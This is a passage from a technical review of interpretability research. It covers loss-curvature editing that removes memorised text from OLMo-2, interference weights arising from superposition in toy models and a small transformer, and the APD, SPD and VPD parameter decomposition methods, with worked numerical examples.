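Suppose a 2×2 matrix has input eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and gradient eigenvalues of 4 and 1. The table shows the curvature of each coefficient.

| | Input direction v₁ (μ = 10) | Input direction v₂ (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction u₁ (λ = 4) | 40 | 4 |
| Output direction u₂ (λ = 1) | 10 | 1 |

The total is 55, so the first coefficient accounts for 73% of the curvature. An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would delete the other three coefficients.

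The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients, so this method will delete a large coefficient in a flat direction before a tiny one in a steep direction. Optimal Brain Damage does account for size, multiplying the curvature by the squared weight. Unlike truncation, this method can leave the edited matrix at full rank.

### Why memorised text looks flat

Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights makes the model forget it. Merullo and colleagues argue that the loss looks flat along the same directions when averaged over many examples. Extending the chief executive example shows how both can be true. Suppose one direction stores the fact, another is needed for every token, and the loss is quadratic in each.

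| Curvature | On the fact's own token | On any other token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that stores the fact | 20 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Direction that every token uses | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the fact's own token, the loss curves 1,000 times as sharply along the fact's direction as along the shared one, but averaged over all tokens it curves only a thousandth as sharply. Moving the weights by 1 along the fact's direction would raise the loss by 10 nats on that token and by 0.00001 nats overall. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of different examples "largely cancel" in the average. "Are diluted" would be more accurate, because this kind of curvature is never negative and so cannot cancel.

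In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

### What OLMo-2 lost

They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A few directions usually account for most of the curvature, so the edit probably deleted far more than 40% of the coefficients in those six matrices.

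To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from a passage in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They used half of their 1,000 memorised passages to choose the settings and the other half for the final test. They also asked the model for the last 8 tokens of each of 512 famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. The table compares their edit with singular value truncation and with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns a mask to make the model forget particular passages.

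| OLMo-2 7B | Original | Curvature edit | Truncation | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

Exact recitation fails if even one token changes. If each of 48 tokens independently had a 7% chance of changing, only about 3% of passages would survive intact. The fall from 99.9% to 3.4% could therefore result from fairly modest damage to each token. But general damage can't explain the whole effect, because BalancedSubnet harmed ordinary predictions more and left most of the quotations intact.

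Truncation did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the result does not depend on K-FAC alone. On a smaller version with a billion weights, 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after truncation. Neither method erased the passages completely. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact recitation after the curvature edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

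The edit raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.18 nats. The drop in performance on other tests depended on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept | One example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions, 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with its source, 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | PopQA, 80.7% to 59.8% |
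| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Quotations, 99.9% to 16.1% |

BalancedSubnet raised the loss on ordinary text slightly more, by 0.21 nats, but kept 97% of the original accuracy on PopQA and 90% on GSM8K. The two edits therefore had nearly the same effect on average loss but did very different amounts of harm to factual recall and arithmetic.

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Among 26 kinds of factual relation, it barely affected common ones such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering of relations by frequency is approximate because it relies on measurements from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

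In mathematics, the edited model often seemed to use the right method but get the arithmetic wrong. One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word up to "20 + 80 + 160", but it then gave 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a test of multi-step arithmetic, and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. Computer science questions were unaffected.

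### When forgetting helps

Merullo and colleagues got a different result from a vision transformer with 86 million weights. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising each image. They then edited the MLP matrices in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Before | After curvature edit | After truncation |
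|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The same kind of network reached 77.2% on new images when trained without wrong labels, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to them. The edited network also gave most of the mislabelled images their true labels, which means it had already learned to recognise them, but the memorised labels had overridden the correct ones. Removing small singular values from classifiers with shuffled labels similarly improved test accuracy in the earlier experiments.

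### Unwanted memorisation or specialised knowledge

The vision result suggests that a network would be better off without its flat part. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, which did the work, discusses a related idea from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He suggested that models might improve if developers removed some of their knowledge and kept only a "cognitive core". Scores on some logic tests rose slightly after the edit, which is consistent with his suggestion.

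The vision experiment deliberately put useless information into the network. Memorising random labels helps the network only on the images it memorised, whereas much of what a language model memorises is true. An edit that cuts a model's accuracy on factual questions by a fifth removes knowledge that its users want. Goodfire accepts that the method can be "heavy-handed", and describes the flat directions as containing "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns".

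In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect useful knowledge in these weights. They study a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for only N features. They prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the strength of the feature within it. A feature of strength 5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks below a feature of strength 0.2 in a task that makes up half of the data, which has a utility of 0.1.

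In this simplified setting, a large network has the next items in the ranking that a small one lacks, and many of them serve rare tasks. Huang and colleagues also added new tasks, at controlled frequencies, to the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the infrequent, complex tasks. Deleting the weights that matter least on average may therefore remove much of a larger model's advantage over a smaller one. This would also explain why pruned models and smaller models lose facts in the same way, as Jin and colleagues found.

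Arithmetic is harder to classify. The model may have memorised many individual sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may have a precise general procedure that uses directions few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and say that flat directions could contain sophisticated structure. Their results show that arithmetic depends on the deleted coefficients, but not how the model uses them.

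Whether the deleted coefficients are irrelevant depends on the evaluation data. They are nearly irrelevant to logical reasoning but essential for naming chief executives. In the vision transformer, they are essential for reproducing the training labels but harm performance on new images. The sample used to calculate curvature also affects which coefficients the method deletes. If text about the chief executive made up 1% of that sample, the average curvature of that fact's direction would be 0.2. The direction would then rank above the one that every token uses, and the edit would keep it.

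The flat part may still contain true noise. The edit deletes everything below its cutoff at once, so it removes any weights that do nothing on any text along with weights that hold a rare fact. Separating them would require finding coefficients that can be removed without harming recitation, factual recall, arithmetic or the average loss.

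## Interference between features that share the same weights

Unlike weights that store a rare fact, which are useful on a few inputs, some connections are useful on none. Training cannot remove them because they come from superposition, in which a network packs many features into fewer dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, and in superposition some of these directions must overlap.

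### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One of these networks has five features and two dimensions. It multiplies the input x by a 2×5 matrix W, multiplies the result by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

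If five features are nearly always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If the five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, it stores all of them, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If each direction has length 1, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between them. The table shows the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU.

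| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative outputs and a small negative bias can remove the two weak positive ones. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive. But if the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. The network makes occasional mistakes in exchange for storing three more features.

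A perfect reconstruction would need WᵀW to have ones on its diagonal and zeros in the other 20 positions. No W can achieve this, because that matrix has rank 5 and WᵀW has rank at most 2. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may likewise be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own dimension.

### From overlapping features to unintended weights

A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature or token on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. The entries of WᵀW are virtual weights. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because features overlap and is useless or harmful to the network.

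Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* extended the idea from features to the weights between two layers. Suppose feature A should raise output P by 1, so the network writes along P's direction whenever A is active. If the direction of another output, Q, overlaps with P's by 0.3, then A also raises Q by 0.3, even if A and Q are unrelated. If another input feature, B, overlaps with A by 0.3, it raises P by 0.3 and Q by 0.09, so the one intended weight, from A to P, has produced three unintended ones.

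This noise differs from what remains of the random starting weights, which further training could in principle erase. If a network stores n features as directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared entries of WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between those directions, must add up to at least n²/m. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum is 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries must add up to at least 400, which gives those entries a typical size of at least 0.2. No training method can go below this minimum while the network keeps all the features at full strength, though the random start can influence which features overlap.

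### Two definitions and a comparison of seeds

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a network of this size, with each feature active 2% of the time. Its task was to reproduce its input, so the 100 virtual weights on the diagonal are the intended ones. They proposed two definitions of interference:

1. Interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight that the network would have without the bottleneck.
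2. A virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss.

Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the network has 0.7. The weight contains interference of −0.3 under the first definition, but is entirely real under the second, because the network does worse without it. The second definition can be applied without knowing the ideal network, which is an advantage. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a model with 10 million features has 100 trillion feature pairs.

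Olah and colleagues then trained the network again from a different random seed and compared the virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. They had stopped training early because this made the result look more like an earlier one-layer language model. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference became more structured but still differed between runs.

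Disagreement between seeds is not a reliable sign of noise in general. The toy model's features were independent, so nothing in the data favored one arrangement over another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained image classifiers that had to represent 100 classes in 20 dimensions. The pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 across seeds. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, end up close together in every run, so a weight can recur across runs and still be a by-product of overlap.

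Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that they reinforce each other. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference depends on how features occur together as well as on the angles between them. Geometry alone therefore can't identify the useless weights.

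Size can't distinguish interference weights from real ones either. Olah and colleagues showed this with a harder toy model, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its ideal network has about 200 nonzero weights out of a possible 16,384, and many interference weights in the compressed version are as large as real ones. They had seen the same overlap in size in a language model's feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

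In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harder model but froze the matrix that compresses the features. They learned a ranking of the virtual weights by training masks of every size, from one weight to nearly all of them. Their ranking identified the real weights much better than the simple scores Olah and colleagues had tried, which used weight size and how often features were active together.

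Removing some of the interference weights lowered the loss below the full model's, so those weights had been hurting performance. But part of the improvement might come from new learning, because a mask over 16,384 virtual weights can produce matrices that no 16-dimensional network could represent.

### Writing out a small language model

The Transformer Circuits Thread study by Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a tiny transformer language model. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and has a loss of 3.38 nats.

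Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues first replaced the 1,024 neurons of the MLP block with 4,096 learned features, using a small additional network called a transcoder. The transcoder does not reproduce the block perfectly, so they added its error back to the outputs and left that error out of their measurements. The model has no normalisation, so each direct path is a fixed product of matrices, which they multiplied out for every pair of endpoints. "Input" in the table means one of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions.

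| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | output scores | 21.0 million |
| Input | MLP features | 21.0 million |
| MLP features | output scores | 16.8 million |
| Input, through one of four attention heads | output scores | 83.9 million |
| Input, through one of four attention heads | MLP features | 83.9 million |
| Input | another input, setting how much a head attends to it | 104.9 million |

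The total is 331,350,016 virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters that produce them.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. A useless weight has an effectiveness near zero, and a harmful one has a negative helpfulness.

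They define effectiveness as an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. The estimate uses the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the scores behind them. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²p(1−p)

Here s is how active the source is, p is the probability of the output token, and the average is over all the text. Like Optimal Brain Damage, this formula multiplies half a curvature by the squared weight.

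By this formula, even a large weight has almost no effect on ordinary text if it connects two things that almost never occur together. Suppose a weight of 1 comes from an input token, so that s is 1 whenever that token is present. If the output token then has a probability of 20%, the weight's effectiveness is 0.08 nats per use. If the probability is 0.001%, the same weight has an effectiveness of 0.000005 nats, which is 16,000 times less.

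An effective weight can improve or worsen the model's predictions. In the 20% case, removing the weight would lower the output token's probability to 8.4%. This raises the loss by 0.86 nats if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.14 nats otherwise. The weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for every virtual weight on 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness mainly for random samples of the weights, using a billion tokens.

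### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The main example is ACETYLCHOLINE, a chemical name that appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three main paths gives "E" the highest score. The direct path from the input scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

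The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. If training had set each virtual weight separately, nothing would have made this one large. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

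The weight does little damage, because other paths lower the score of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

Sorting weights by effectiveness makes less difference for some other features. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text already connect it to the pieces of Chinese characters that it helps predict. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights connect to Arabic script. Sorting moves those weights down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top.

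Large weights can also be misleading because their effects can cancel. Another feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. These inputs reach the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, so their total is roughly constant. The most important weights are negative ones from other kinds of blank space, which keep the feature from activating there.

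### How many of the virtual weights are noise

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. They did not retrain or adjust the remaining weights.

| Removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

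Removing 99% of the virtual weights leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, and does serious damage. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse at every level of removal.

Effectiveness varies over about ten orders of magnitude, but its distribution has a single peak, so no natural cutoff separates the useful weights from the rest. Weights with very low effectiveness have almost no effect on the loss. Those with moderate effectiveness include both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective weights are all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight is at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training seems to have corrected the harmful weights that had large effects and left many that had small effects.

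Helpfulness gives another estimate of the noise. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. These shares are a poor measure of importance, because many averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. In total, the helpful weights in the sample contribute about 13 times as much as the harmful ones take away.

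A small share of the weights provides most of the benefit. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of virtual weights provide 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that the top 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates assume that the effects of removing separate weights add up, which they may not.

Losing 10% of the helpfulness is not negligible. Total helpfulness, scaled up from the sample to all the virtual weights, is about 6.1 nats, so a 10% loss would be about 0.6 nats before counting any gain from removing harmful weights. A 1% loss would be about 0.06 nats, close to the 0.07 nats measured when only the most effective 15% of weights remained, so the two scores give similar results at that tolerance.

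### Why these are not shares of the original parameters

The virtual weights are products of shared matrices, so changing one also changes others. Each entry in the matrix that produces output scores affects all 29,696 virtual weights leading to one output token. Setting just one virtual weight to zero usually creates a matrix that no choice of the original parameters could produce. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that 70% of this model's parameters are noise.

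In the pentagon, 20 of the 25 virtual weights (80%) are unintended. But all 25 come from only ten numbers in W, and the network needs all ten to place its five features, though the pentagon as a whole can be rotated freely. In the language model, removing 70% of the virtual weights leaves 99 million, still 34 times the number of original parameters.

The unintended weights are therefore a side effect of storing the useful ones. They can make up a large share of the connections between features even in a network with no spare parameters. Weight-sparse transformers avoid this problem, but decomposing the original parameters does not necessarily avoid it, because multiplying the parts from successive layers gives virtual weights with the same kind of interference.

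Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a network small enough to read. But 2.43% of the virtual weights is still about 8 million, and 13.6% is 45 million. They doubt that a better score would help much, since helpfulness already measures each weight's effect on the loss directly. They blame the basis, the set of tokens and features between which they measured the weights.

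The same computation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model learns that any of 500 French tokens makes any of the same 500 tokens more likely to come next. Connecting the tokens directly takes 250,000 virtual weights, while connecting them through a single "French" feature takes 1,000. Filtering out noise could not achieve this reduction, because all 250,000 weights are helpful.

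This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that a better basis exists. Some of the learned MLP features still respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A larger or better-trained model could have a different share of interference.

### Whether safety research can ignore interference

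If researchers could safely ignore interference weights, they would have a better chance of understanding a whole network from its weights, instead of studying one input at a time. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that research on alignment can ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than real weights. They are not fully convinced, and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

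The main reason for caution is a proposed link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Suppose an attacker wants to raise one output in a network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with the overlap spread evenly. Changing the matching input feature by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 before the bias and the ReLU. Spreading a change of the same total size over all the overlapping features raises it by 0.22. Each interference weight adds a little because the attacker chooses changes that all push the output in the same direction, which rarely happens by chance.

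In experiments on small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also tested the reverse by training toy networks to resist attacks. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and had about half the average interference of ordinary networks.

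The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier whose superposition they could not directly measure or change. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, on versions of ResNet18 with different levels of resistance to adversarial attack. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis accept that adversarial examples may have other causes too.

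Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap between classes by changing the number of dimensions just before a classifier's final layer. With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlap predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded in networks with little overlap, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

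Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on ordinary training text, where other paths keep the score of "utions" low after "IN". An attacker could search for unusual text where those paths don't keep it low. A weight with a low effectiveness score can therefore be functionally irrelevant on the training data and still matter on inputs designed to exploit it.

Attackers may not need access to the network's weights. Gong (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, reports that interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small models also predictably change the behaviour of larger models, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights.

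## How parameter decomposition methods treat the remainder

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts, ideally one for each learned mechanism. The parts must add up to the original weights, so any noise in the weights has to be included in one or more of the parts.

In the lottery ticket example, training moved the weights (a, b) of the function f(x) = (a+b)x from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.9, 1.1). These final weights are the sum of (1, 1), which produces all of the function's output, and (−0.1, 0.1), which is left over from the random start and has no effect. A decomposition can put this leftover in any of three places.

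| Where the leftover goes | Working part | Part that no input needs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a remainder | (1, 1) | – | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Into a part of its own | (1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Into the working part | (0.9, 1.1) | – | (0, 0) |

Every row adds up to the original weights and gives the right output, but the last one describes noise as part of the mechanism.

A leftover can also make a wrong decomposition look right. Suppose a network multiplies every input by 2, using the same weight for English and French text. Someone could split that weight into an "English" part of 2, a "French" part of 2 and a leftover of −2. The three add up to 2, and the English part alone gives the right output on English text, yet the network has no separate mechanisms for the two languages. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives a general version of this example, in which the parts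 are expert networks unrelated to the original and one last part makes up the difference.

To rule this out, the paper requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded parts is wholly or partly removed. On English text, keeping the French part but removing the leftover would give 4x, so the false decomposition fails. Nobody can check every combination in a real network, since even 1,000 unneeded parts have 2^1000 combinations. Three successive methods approximate the requirement: attribution-based, stochastic and adversarial parameter decomposition (APD, SPD and VPD).

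### From gradients to random masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced APD, in which each component is a full set of weights for the whole network. Training pushes the components to sum to the original weights, to have low rank, and to reproduce the output on each input with as few of them as possible. To find which components an input uses, APD multiplies the gradient of the outputs by each component's weights, which estimates how much the outputs would change without that component. It then keeps up to a preset number of the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves.

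APD was tested on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. The network's 2×5 matrix W has one column for each feature. When only feature 1 is active, the network doesn't need the other four columns. The natural mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition can't find them because W has rank 2, so it gives only two parts.

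APD found five components with almost exactly the right directions, but their columns were about 11% too short. The components still added up to W, so the missing length had to be in other components. The paper tentatively attributes this to interference in the network's outputs, which each component may have reproduced by picking up small pieces of the others' columns. Parts of one mechanism therefore ended up in the components for others, even though the matrix has only ten weights and all of them are in use.

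APD is also impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network. Decomposing the 24 matrices of the 67-million-weight language model into 10,000 components would require about 280 billion numbers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single matrices. A subcomponent of a 768×3072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which is necessary if it stores features in superposition.

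SPD also replaced the gradients with a causal importance, a learned score g from 0 to 1 for how far an input needs a subcomponent. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with a score of 1 always stays whole, one with a score of 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with a score of 0 can lose any amount. Training penalises both changes in the output and high scores, so a score stays high only where removing the subcomponent would do damage.

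Random masks show that the English and French parts are false. On English text, the masks change the network's weight from 2 to 2 + 2r₁ − 2r₂. The masked weight is still 2 on average, but for inputs of 1 and −1 the output has a mean squared error of 0.67.

On the five-feature network, SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, with lengths within about 1% of the true ones, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. Bushnaq and colleagues credit the improvement in lengths over APD to dropping APD's penalty on rank, which had shrunk the components and forced others to compensate. SPD doesn't need that penalty because its subcomponents are already rank-one.

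The two methods split up another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, in different ways. APD split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that work together on almost every input, which makes them a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights was evidently not enough to determine the correct split. These toy networks also have few unneeded weights, so they are a poor test of where a method puts noise.

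### How VPD works

In SPD, any gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents simply went missing whenever the masks were in use. VPD treats this gap as a part in its own right, the remainder, and tests whether the network needs it. Bushnaq and colleagues developed VPD for their 2026 work on the 67-million-weight model. Its training repeats five steps:

1. Write each matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. The remainder Δ is the original matrix minus all its subcomponents, so the total is always exact.
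2. Run some text through the original model, and give everything that enters its 24 matrices to a second network. This importance network scores every subcomponent at every position in the text. The score of Δ is always zero.
3. Choose a mask between the score and 1 for each subcomponent, and between 0 and 1 for Δ. Rebuild a random selection of the matrices from the masked pieces.
4. Run the same text through the rebuilt model and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
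5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the divergence and three penalties, which are on high scores, on frequent use and on the size of Δ.

Because Δ has a score of zero, training removes a varying amount of it on every input. Δ can still contain something useful, but removing that part raises the divergence until the subcomponents take it over.

Half of the divergence in step 5 comes from random masks and half from adversarial masks, which a separate optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible. In the English and French example, keeping the French part whole and removing the leftover raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 4. With hundreds of false parts, the errors from random masks would mostly cancel, but adversarial masks could make them all push the output in the same direction.

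The penalty on high scores is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents and positions, where g is the score and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start but 0.40 at the end, so training eventually pushes small scores to zero.

One rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs if they share an input or output direction, and the frequency penalty is meant to discourage this. Suppose each job arises at 500 of the 32,768 positions in a training batch, with no overlap. The penalty on scores is the same for one piece used 1,000 times as for two pieces used 500 times each. The frequency penalty multiplies each piece's number of uses, n, by log₂(1+n). The total is 9,967 for the single piece and 8,969 for the pair, so training favours splitting the single piece in two.

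Together, these two penalties increase the loss for each subcomponent counted as needed. At the end of training they contributed 0.22 to the total loss, and the model needed about 205 subcomponents at each position, so each one added roughly 0.001 nats. VPD will tend to give a low score to a subcomponent whose effect at some position is smaller than that, even if the effect is not zero. About 200 such omissions could add up to 0.2 nats.

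Judging by its dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. It can therefore learn complicated rules for when a subcomponent matters, and those rules are not part of the decomposed weights.

Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank, so it could contain something complicated. Testing with masks should prevent this, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that the tests are imperfect in practice. They therefore also penalise the average squared entry of Δ, with a coefficient of 10 million.

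### What VPD found in the language model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents for the 24 matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, which they define as having an average importance above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them at a typical position.

Many of the live subcomponents have recognisable functions. In the attention part of the model's second layer, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it". Another two are used at nearly every position and together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduces that attention.

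The number of live subcomponents also does not depend much on how many the method allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed half, twice or four times as many, the count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count is lower because "alive" is defined differently here, as being used at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, which imitate a layer with learned features, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the number available.

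The next table shows how well the model predicts text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
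| Those with importance above 0 at that position | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the remainder raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.25 nats for deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. But reducing the original model's loss by that last 0.01 nats took the final 17.6% of its training compute. The remainder is therefore functionally irrelevant at a tolerance of 0.05 nats, but not at 0.001 nats.

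The other rows also remove subcomponents, but the selection differs at each position. Keeping only the subcomponents that score above zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so the ones VPD classifies as unneeded do contribute something together. Random masks leave the zero-scoring subcomponents at half strength on average, which gives a loss between those from keeping and removing them fully. Also removing the subcomponents that score between 0 and 0.1 adds only another 0.01 nats.

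Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have made the lower rows look better by training on those masks directly. They didn't because a decomposition can reproduce the output under one fixed choice of masks without describing the network correctly, as the English and French parts do. They compare VPD with earlier work that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, which performed as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The equivalent figure for VPD was 8 to 27% with every layer decomposed, although the two original models may not have used their training equally efficiently.

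### How much of the matrices the live subcomponents cover

The number of live subcomponents limits how much of the original matrices they can cover, because each subcomponent can account for at most one unit of rank. Each of the 24 matrices has a shorter side of 768, so its rank is at most 768 and the total rank is at most 18,432. The percentages below are this report's calculations from Bushnaq and colleagues' counts.

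| Layer | Live subcomponents | Needed at a typical position | Largest share of total rank they can span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,709 | 45 | 80% |
| 2nd | 848 | 19 | 18% |
| 3rd | 1,943 | 50 | 42% |
| 4th | 3,472 | 92 | 75% |
| All | 9,972 | 205 | 54% |

The true shares may be lower, because subcomponents of the same matrix can overlap. The shares vary greatly within a layer. In the second layer, the attention query matrix has 15 live subcomponents, accounting for at most 2% of its rank, while the value matrix has 226, accounting for at most 29%.

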